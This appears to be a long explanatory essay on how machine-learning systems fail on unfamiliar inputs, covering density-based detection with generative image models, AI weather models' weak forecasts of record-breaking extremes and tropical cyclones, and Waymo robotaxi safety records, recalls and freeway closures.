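Detecting unfamiliar inputs is even harder when they are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 unfamiliar and 4,995 ordinary ones, so more than 98% of the flags are false alarms. People who check the flags may soon stop taking them seriously. Some of the 90 will also be inputs the network would have handled correctly, such as a clear X-ray from a new scanner.

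### Why density is a poor test of familiarity

Estimating the training distribution directly seems a more principled approach. A developer trains a second model to estimate the density p(x) of the inputs, and the system declines to answer when the estimated density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They used generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in their training data, including Glow, which calculates the density exactly.

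They trained Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and measured the density it gave to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They report the result in bits per dimension, the number of bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each brightness value. Fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits on average and the house numbers only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 brightness values, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2^3,300 times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and so did Glow when it was trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher density.

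This can happen because the inputs with the highest density need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 10^70 times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but it will almost certainly never occur. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation. The brightness values of house numbers vary less than those of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the house numbers lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher.

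Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this explanation by adding faint random noise to the house numbers. The noise raised the images' variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10, but their density fell below that of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so variance cannot be the reason. Noise also makes an image harder to compress, and Lu and colleagues argue that simplicity matters instead. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density using several kinds of network, including some not designed to estimate it. Smooth, plain images had the highest density and busy, detailed ones the lowest. For four of the networks, the rank correlation between density and how small an image becomes as a JPEG file was between 0.58 and 0.90.

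The models' ranking of test images by density hardly depends on the training images. Lu and colleagues retrained three models on the lowest-density tenth of the training set, which consists of complicated pictures, and all three still ranked simple test images highest. They then trained each model on a single complicated picture. For two of the three, including Glow, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.84 or higher. The third, PixelCNN++, gave high density to images that resembled the one it had seen, which is closer to what a detector should do. An untrained Glow already preferred simple images, though less strongly, while the other two models developed the preference only with training.

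Among the larger networks, only Meta's DINOv2 showed little sign of assigning higher density to simpler images on CIFAR-10, possibly because Lu and colleagues had to enlarge the tiny images for it. It did show the pattern on full-sized photographs of eagles. Most of the evidence concerns images, and density estimates are only one way of detecting unfamiliar inputs. On a wildlife camera, a density test would probably accept a picture taken through a fogged lens, because the picture is simple, and reject some ordinary pictures of animals in thick undergrowth. Others had proposed adjusting the density for the compressed size of the image, but when Lu and colleagues tried this with Glow, the adjusted density still ranked images from simple to complex. They do not know why so many different networks produce this ranking.

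## AI weather models and events absent from their training data

The limits of the training data are easier to find in weather forecasting than in photography. OOD detection is hard for photographs partly because nobody can say exactly where familiar ones end and unfamiliar ones begin. Pressure, temperature and rainfall are numbers, and archives record how high or low each has gone at every place on Earth. Researchers can test a network on weather beyond those limits, or delete the most extreme weather from the archive and train a network on the rest. They can also compare the network with a strong method that forecasters have used for over half a century, which is to solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a computer. Those equations apply to a record heatwave as well as to an average day.

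AI weather models have caught up with these physics-based models since 2022. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, beat HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures. The comparison is closer for extreme weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and separates extremes that are rare but present in the training data from record-breaking events that exceed them. For extremes within the training data, AI models mostly do better at forecasting hot and cold spells and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tend to be better at forecasting the peak strength of storms. Only a handful of the studies cover record-breaking events, and most of those favour physics-based models.

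### How the models step the atmosphere forward

An AI weather model learns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. To make one, a weather centre runs a physics-based model over past decades and keeps correcting it with the observations of the time. Nearly all the global models discussed here learned from ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, which describes the atmosphere at points a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 km at the equator). The network is a function M that turns the state of the atmosphere at one moment into the state a few hours later:

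x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where x(t) is the state and θ stands for the network's parameters. In FourCastNet, an early model from the chip maker NVIDIA, the state consists of 20 quantities at each of about a million grid points. In training, the right answer is the next state in the archive. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps, each starting from the output of the one before, so errors can build up. The model contains no equations of motion. Its only information about how a cyclone grows comes from the archive, which for 1979 to 2015 amounts to about 54,000 snapshots.

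### Deleting the strong cyclones

Gray swans are events that are physically possible but so rare that the record contains none, which makes it hard to test a model on them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by deleting real storms from FourCastNet's training data.

The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and lower pressure means a stronger storm. They deleted every snapshot in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere between 30°S and 30°N, along with the two snapshots before it. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. The table shows this training set with the four others they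 used.

| Training set | What they deleted | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Strong intensification, though somewhat too weak |
| Random cut | A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| No strong cyclones | The quarter described above | Weakening, or a stall near 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | About half of that quarter | Many western Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
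| None in the North Atlantic | About a tenth of that quarter | Many North Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. ERA5 understates the strength of cyclones, so they counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, which gives 5,100 forecasts for each training set and starting time.

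Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023, is an example. Networks trained with strong cyclones forecast the rapid intensification about a day late, but in almost all their forecasts Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without them, Lee weakened at first and then slowly restrengthened, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasters relying on those networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign in the output that the forecast was wrong.

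The other storms followed the same pattern. If the forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted its deepening with some success on the first day, then predicted almost no further deepening. If the forecast began a day after, when the starting state already lay outside the training data, they predicted that the storm would weaken while it was getting stronger. This tendency to predict familiar intensities resembles the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found in image networks. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

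The random cut shows that the smaller dataset did not cause the failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones still matched the others on global weather, on cyclones of Categories 1 and 2, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms. A developer who looked only at the usual average scores would have had no reason to prefer one network to another.

Even after the deletions, the training data contained plenty of storms from outside the tropics, whose pressure often falls below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. In the tropics, wind speed rises steeply as pressure drops, while farther north low pressure quite often comes with little wind. The remaining storms therefore had the right values of pressure and wind but in the wrong combinations, and training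 on them did not help the networks.

Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without any from the western Pacific still forecast that all the test storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues call this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the location. A network could have learned that strong cyclones do not occur in the western Pacific, just as an X-ray network can learn each hospital's pneumonia rate. Overlap was missing in both cases, because the event being forecast had no chance of appearing in training. The likely difference is that a cyclone's growth depends very little on its longitude, so a network that makes little use of longitude loses little accuracy when the longitude is new.

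Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of cyclones. Above the layer of air near the ground, the wind circling the centre should satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity, and f a number that expresses the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the network had seen strong cyclones. Physical inconsistency therefore does not seem to be what separates the successful networks from the others, and forcing a network to respect the law might not make it forecast gray swans.

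These findings cover only one network and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in the same way, but they lacked the resources to test this by training larger models repeatedly from scratch.

### Dubai's rain in 2024

Two of the same researchers, with new colleagues, used a real storm to study transfer between regions in newer models. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours on a 100 km square around Dubai, according to ERA5. The highest figure for that square in the models' training period was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026) examined three AI models' forecasts of this storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, both predicted a peak of more than 50 mm. Even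 eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted over 40 mm. The third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead.

GraphCast could have done this by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai, or by learning from equally strong storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. Translocation was certainly possible, because the Dubai storm was a mid-latitude cyclone and the training data contained many such cyclones between 20°N and 50°N with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm. Around Dubai, the southerly wind had been about as strong before, and the humidity about as high. Only their combination, which carried an unprecedented amount of moisture northwards, was new there.

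To find out which it was, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on altered data. They left rainfall around Dubai unchanged but capped rainfall from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm. The altered model's rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure. Its global accuracy hardly changed over 72 test dates.

This is good evidence that GraphCast applied what it had learned elsewhere to Dubai, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The FourCastNet experiment deleted strong storms, whereas this one kept them and gave them the wrong rainfall. A model that learns that very moist storms bring 30 mm should predict about 30 mm for Dubai, however good it is at extrapolating.

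Sun and colleagues also measured how GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai responds to conditions elsewhere. The forecast responded to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, farther away than sound could travel in six hours. They suggest that the model may have learned from distant storms through these long-range connections, but acknowledge that this result does not prove it. A network that uses the same weights everywhere can transfer what it learns from one region to another without such connections.

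Physics-based forecasts of the storm were also accurate, so the Dubai case does not show that AI forecasts were better. ECMWF reports in its newsletter that an early ensemble version of AIFS predicted about as much rain for Dubai as the physics-based ensemble in forecasts from 12 April onwards, and less than the physics-based ensemble in earlier forecasts.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

A single storm cannot show how reliable this kind of transfer is. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, on every record over land outside Antarctica in 2018 and 2020. They defined records separately for each grid point and calendar month. A temperature in June 2020 counts as a heat record if it exceeds every June temperature in ERA5 at that point from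 1979 to 2017. They defined cold and wind records in the same way, and did not update these thresholds after 2017 because the models would not learn from later events.

The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points, so these are not all separate events. Heat records still made up only about 1 in 1,100 of the cases across 244,450 points and two times of day, too few to affect an average score much.

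Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days.

The AI models forecast heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit close to its previous maximum. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but much less, and its error for cold records barely depended on the margin. The AI models also predicted too few records.

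HRES's advantage does not seem to depend on details of the comparison. HRES also did better in 2018, when conditions in the tropical Pacific were quite different. Zhang and colleagues had scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather, so they repeated the test with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that could be scored against the same reference as HRES. HRES still did better. The main comparison even gave the AI models a slight advantage, because their starting states used observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's start time, compared with three hours for HRES.

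A temperature that breaks the June record in Siberia is normal in many warmer places, so global AI models could learn from other regions, as GraphCast did for Dubai. On average, examples from other regions did not make up for the missing local ones. Siberian heat may differ too much from heat elsewhere for those examples to help, much as training on storms outside the tropics did not help with predicting tropical cyclones.

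### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on extreme events can reward bad forecasting. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain type of young cyclone deepens to 940 hPa in 10% of cases and stays at 990 hPa in the other 90%, and that nothing in the data available at forecast time shows which will happen. The table compares three ways of forecasting such storms by their root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

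| Forecast | Error, all storms | Error, storms that reach 940 hPa |
|---|---|---|
| Always 985 hPa | 15 hPa | 45 hPa |
| 940 hPa in a random tenth of cases, otherwise 990 | 21 hPa | 47 hPa |
| Always 940 hPa | 47 hPa | 0 hPa |

The third forecast is useless because it warns of a strong storm every time, but it would get a perfect score if the evaluation included only storms that became strong. In the same way, a physics-based model that predicted temperatures that were too high everywhere could score best on heat records.

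Zhang and colleagues therefore looked beyond this score. The overall errors of HRES were similar in size to those of the AI models, so it was not exaggerating all the time. They also checked for false alarms, using precision (the share of predicted records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that the model predicted). They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts to make it predict records more or less often, and found that HRES had the higher precision at any given recall. Raising the AI models' forecasts would therefore not have made them match HRES, whereas some X-ray networks needed only a new threshold at a new hospital.

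In a last check, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, keeping those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. Selecting cases this way avoids the dilemma completely, but the set is much smaller and leaves out all the records that GraphCast failed to predict.

### Good tracks and weak winds

The AI models in that study each give a single forecast. Newer ones produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show how uncertain the weather is. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these newer models with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 178 tropical cyclones of Category 1 or higher, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Each ensemble had about 50 forecasts, extending up to 15 days ahead.

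The track score is based on a smooth probability map made from the storm's positions in the different ensemble members. It is the negative logarithm of the map's value at the storm's actual position, so lower scores are better. The table gives the results for 2025, when the AI models were FGN and GenCast, both from Google DeepMind.

| Ensemble | Average track score | Storms on which it came first | Members that contained the storm |
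|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 12.13 | 59% | 79% |
| GenCast | 12.55 | 34% | 78% |
| IFS-ENS | 13.06 | 7% | 66% |

FGN beat IFS-ENS on about 90% of storms. The difference of 0.93 in the average score means that FGN typically gave the true position about 2.5 times the probability density that IFS-ENS did. FGN was also the best at placing the regions of strongest wind and lowest pressure.

The track scores cover 41 of the 53 storms, because too few ensemble members contained a recognisable cyclone for the other 12. All the test cases are cyclones that formed, so the benchmark does not measure how often the models predict cyclones that never appear. The advantage was smaller in 2021 to 2023, when an earlier version of GenCast beat IFS-ENS on 68% of storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also mention another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the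 AI ensembles tested.

FGN and GenCast still tended to underestimate peak winds, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data may be part of the reason. Cyclones in ERA5 are also too weak, and those in the AI forecasts resembled them, even though the developers had continued the training on ECMWF's more detailed operational analyses. The forecast cyclones were otherwise plausible, with nearly the right relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference.

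These results are compatible with the failure of FourCastNet. The winds that steer a cyclone extend over thousands of kilometres and are common in the training data, whether or not a strong storm is travelling in them. Even the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones predicted tracks about as well as the others. High intensity is rare in the data, and the newer models also have trouble forecasting intensity. However, FGN and GenCast learned from data that included strong cyclones. A Category 5 storm in 2025 was rare for them but not absent from their training, so the benchmark does not test whether they could forecast one without having seen any.

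Messori and colleagues describe a similar split for a cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted when and where the front would arrive better than physics-based models did, but they did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. One suggestion is that the AI models moved the front at the typical speed of past fronts, which happened to be closer to its actual speed.

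It is still unclear whether AI ensembles forecast records better than single AI forecasts do. Messori and colleagues found that nearly all evaluations of records used single-forecast models, and that there are few independent tests of ensembles. For an exceptional heatwave in northern China in June 2023, one AI ensemble gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble, although the average forecasts of both were too cool in the northeast. Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have the same difficulty with records, because they learn from the same historical data.

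### Three causes of weak forecasts

An AI model may underestimate an extreme event because its training data contain too few examples, because it averages over several possible outcomes, or because it cannot extrapolate. These causes are easy to confuse because they all make a strong storm look weaker in the forecast.

GraphCast underpredicted heavy rain even when it did not have to extrapolate beyond its training data. Sun and colleagues picked the five wettest mid-latitude cyclones in their test years, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a cyclone with 126 mm. Such storms are rare, so they have little influence on the average loss, but rarity may not fully explain the error. FuXi predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The event was equally rare in both forecasts,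 and the main difference was that the outcome was less uncertain at the shorter lead time.

In the invented example of young cyclones, a model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast

0.10 × 940 + 0.90 × 990 = 985 hPa,

a value that occurs in none of the storms. It is still the best single answer by that measure, as the first row of the table shows. Physics-based forecasts suffer from this too when someone averages them. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) includes a hurricane whose strength and location the average of ECMWF's ensemble failed to predict, because the members followed different tracks. Small features suffer most. If a model predicts a sharp band of rain slightly to one side of where it falls, it pays twice, once for the rain that did not come and once for the rain it missed, so a blurred forecast scores better. Networks also learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail,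 which adds to the smoothing. Sun and colleagues think that FuXi is especially smooth because its developers optimised it for forecasts many days ahead.

Averaging can explain why AI models predict too few records, since a model that always predicts 985 hPa never predicts a strong storm. It does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records themselves. A single run of a physics-based model gives one plausible outcome, like the second forecast in the table. If such a run had no better information than the first forecast, its error would be slightly larger even on the strong storms. HRES must therefore have had better information about records, and its advantage was largest at short lead times, when there is the least uncertainty to average over. This suggests that the AI models failed to extrapolate.

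The clearest evidence for such a failure still comes from FourCastNet. The networks trained on randomly cut data and those trained without strong tropical cyclones had the same design, loss and amount of data, and they made forecasts over the same five days. Averaging affected both groups, but only the second failed to forecast a strong tropical cyclone.

### Supplying the missing extremes

Giving rare events more weight in the loss can help when a few examples exist, and ensembles reduce the smoothing, but neither provides information about events missing from the data. The networks whose training data included strong cyclones from another ocean succeeded, which suggests adding suitable examples. A physics-based model could simulate these. Zhang and colleagues propose simulations of other climates, including warmer ones. Sun and colleagues consider inserting artificial cyclones into the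 training data, but note that each storm has to fit into realistic weather around it, or the network may learn something unphysical. According to Messori and colleagues, training on simulations of warmer climates remains largely untested as a way to improve forecasts of record-breaking events.

Simulating enough extremes takes a lot of computation, because a heatwave that occurs once in 1,000 years turns up in only about one of every 1,000 simulated summers. In an article from the University of Chicago, *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, the cyclone researchers suggest that AI models could help decide where new training data would be most useful. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They ran 400 summers in parallel with PlaSim, a relatively simple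 climate model. At regular intervals, an AI model trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output forecast how hot each summer would become. The algorithm then copied the simulations with the hottest forecasts and stopped others. It corrects for this selection when it calculates probabilities. If it makes four copies of a simulation, for example, each copy counts a quarter as much.

With 400 simulations, the method gave accurate return periods (the average time between heatwaves of at least a given size) of up to 50,000 years, compared with only about 50 years for the same number of ordinary simulations. For a heatwave expected once in 10,000 years, it cut computing time more than a hundredfold by most measures, though by less on one measure for France.

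On its own, the AI model misjudged how often heatwaves occur, even those expected about once a decade. It was still useful because it only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim calculated the weather. Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves match those of the real climate. They suggest using the simulated heatwaves to train AI models but have not done so.

A generative network might produce extremes missing from its training data without the help of a physics-based model. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built one called StormGen, which generates the complete hourly rainfall of a storm over southeast Texas from its first hours. In one test, they withheld from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane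 Harvey of 2017. They then gave StormGen the beginning of each and set it to generate an extreme storm. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme, whereas StormGen's instructions specified that it would. The boundary was also defined by combinations of duration and intensity, so StormGen's training data may have included storms that were nearly as long and others that were nearly as intense. The results do not show how likely such a storm is, and Tsao and colleagues recommend treating them as scenarios for testing flood defences.

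Hybrid models already improve forecasts of many ordinary extremes. One type uses a network to correct the output of a physics-based model. Another takes the large-scale winds from an AI model and leaves the details to a physics-based one. Messori and colleagues describe a Chinese system in which FuXi guides the large-scale flow of a physics-based model, combining FuXi's skill at cyclone tracks with the other model's skill at rainfall and cyclone intensity. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the weather at its borders, compared with three days when a conventional global model did. Hybrids can also lose skill in unusual conditions, and few studies have tested them on record-breaking events. Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep running physics-based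 models alongside the AI ones.

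## Robotaxis and rare situations on public roads

Robotaxi companies keep most of their driving data closed to outside researchers, but public records of crashes, recalls and traffic violations show where the cars fail. The best-documented company is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On average, its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but between late 2025 and late 2026 they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

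### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares that estimate with the number of crashes its own cars had, regardless of fault. The first two columns of figures are Waymo's, and the other two are calculated from them.

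| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes fewer | Human drivers, implied | Waymo, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |

Three crashes is a small count, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% interval for a count of three extends to about nine, and nine crashes would still be a reduction of 85%. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo also counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries of any severity, and that its advantage is larger for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

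Results for a single city can be much less certain. In a June 2026 update, Waymo says that its cars had no crashes with serious injuries over their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, and that average drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet just as dangerous as average drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). The human rate is far above the figure of about 1.6 implied by Waymo's airbag data, so the institute evidently counted milder crashes as well. Austin seems to have been an exception, judging by the headline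 of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026), published when the total was lower, reported that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One gap concerns freeways. An earlier version of the safety page where Waymo publishes these comparisons described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets. The data may also have some selection bias, because Waymo takes its cars off the road in conditions they handle badly, while human drivers often keep driving through a storm. Withdrawing the cars is sensible, but it keeps some of the hardest miles out of Waymo's record.

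A crash rate also leaves out dangerous mistakes that do not end in a crash. Waymo reports no collisions from its cars entering closed freeway lanes or from the school-bus fault behind its 2025 recall, so these events do not affect the 95% or 82% figures.

### Thousands of dark traffic signals at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service and told the cars to pull over.

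A team of remote workers that is large enough for every ordinary day can be far too small for such an event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every five hours, independently of the others, and that each answer takes a minute. On average, 3.3 requests are in progress at once, and the number typically varies by about the square root of that, or 1.8, so ten workers can keep up more than 99.9% of the time.

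Now suppose that a blackout makes every car ask for help once every 20 minutes. At first the fleet sends 50 requests a minute, but the ten workers can answer only ten. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when about 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still and the other 200 send ten requests a minute. Doubling the staff would still leave about 600 cars waiting.

The first calculation depends on the cars' requests being independent. In that case, when one car is making a request, the others usually aren't, and the spare capacity needed per car shrinks as the fleet grows. A blackout affects all the cars at once, so their requests no longer average out. Waymo had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

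In the real jams, waiting cars could also block others. Images from that day showed robotaxis obstructing one another, according to the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith speculates that the system for sorting and assigning requests may have lengthened the delays, or that the cars may have lost their wireless connection. Smith and a colleague had earlier called for emergency plans that account for the possibility of remote workers being overwhelmed.

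The cars had encountered dark signals before, and a test of one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well, but thousands of dark signals on one day were new. Waymo's remedy is to send the cars information about regional outages so that they can act more decisively. This reduces the load on the remote workers but removes some of the checks.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta passed such a bus while children were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very probably happened before.

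Waymo recalled the software in December. A recall of this kind usually means a software update, without a trip to a garage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, covers 3,067 vehicles. It describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off again too early. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. As a result, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way.

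The fault came from a distribution shift inside the car's software, while the buses and the roads stayed the same. One part of the software began to supply different predictions to another part, and this caused a misfire in a feature that had not produced this behaviour before. Waymo's engineers noticed the rising number of incidents in October and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault.

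By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents, some of which happened after the recall (Education Week, 2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

An incident on 12 January had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes it. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Human drivers break this rule too, so a fair comparison needs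 their rate of violations, which the public record of Waymo's incidents does not provide.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the 2025 update had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential and has not yet decided whether the update failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

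The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while almost a year had passed since the update, and the fleet's mileage had doubled to more than four million miles a week. Even if the rate per mile had fallen by 80%, most incidents could still have come after the update. But if nearly all of these later incidents happened before March, as Waymo's statement might suggest, the rate that winter was probably about half the earlier rate or higher. Without the dates and the total, outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

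### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways. In June 2026 it filed a recall covering 3,871 vehicles because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

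The update was supposed to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give these zones more priority over other hazards, and slow the cars whenever they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote workers help more. Within about three months, cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

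On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to overtake police officers who were slowing all traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 17 November, Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*).

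Two days later Waymo filed two more recalls. The one for closed lanes, numbered 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, according to the filing and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). One press report gave 3,871 for the November recalls, the same number as in the June filing. Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

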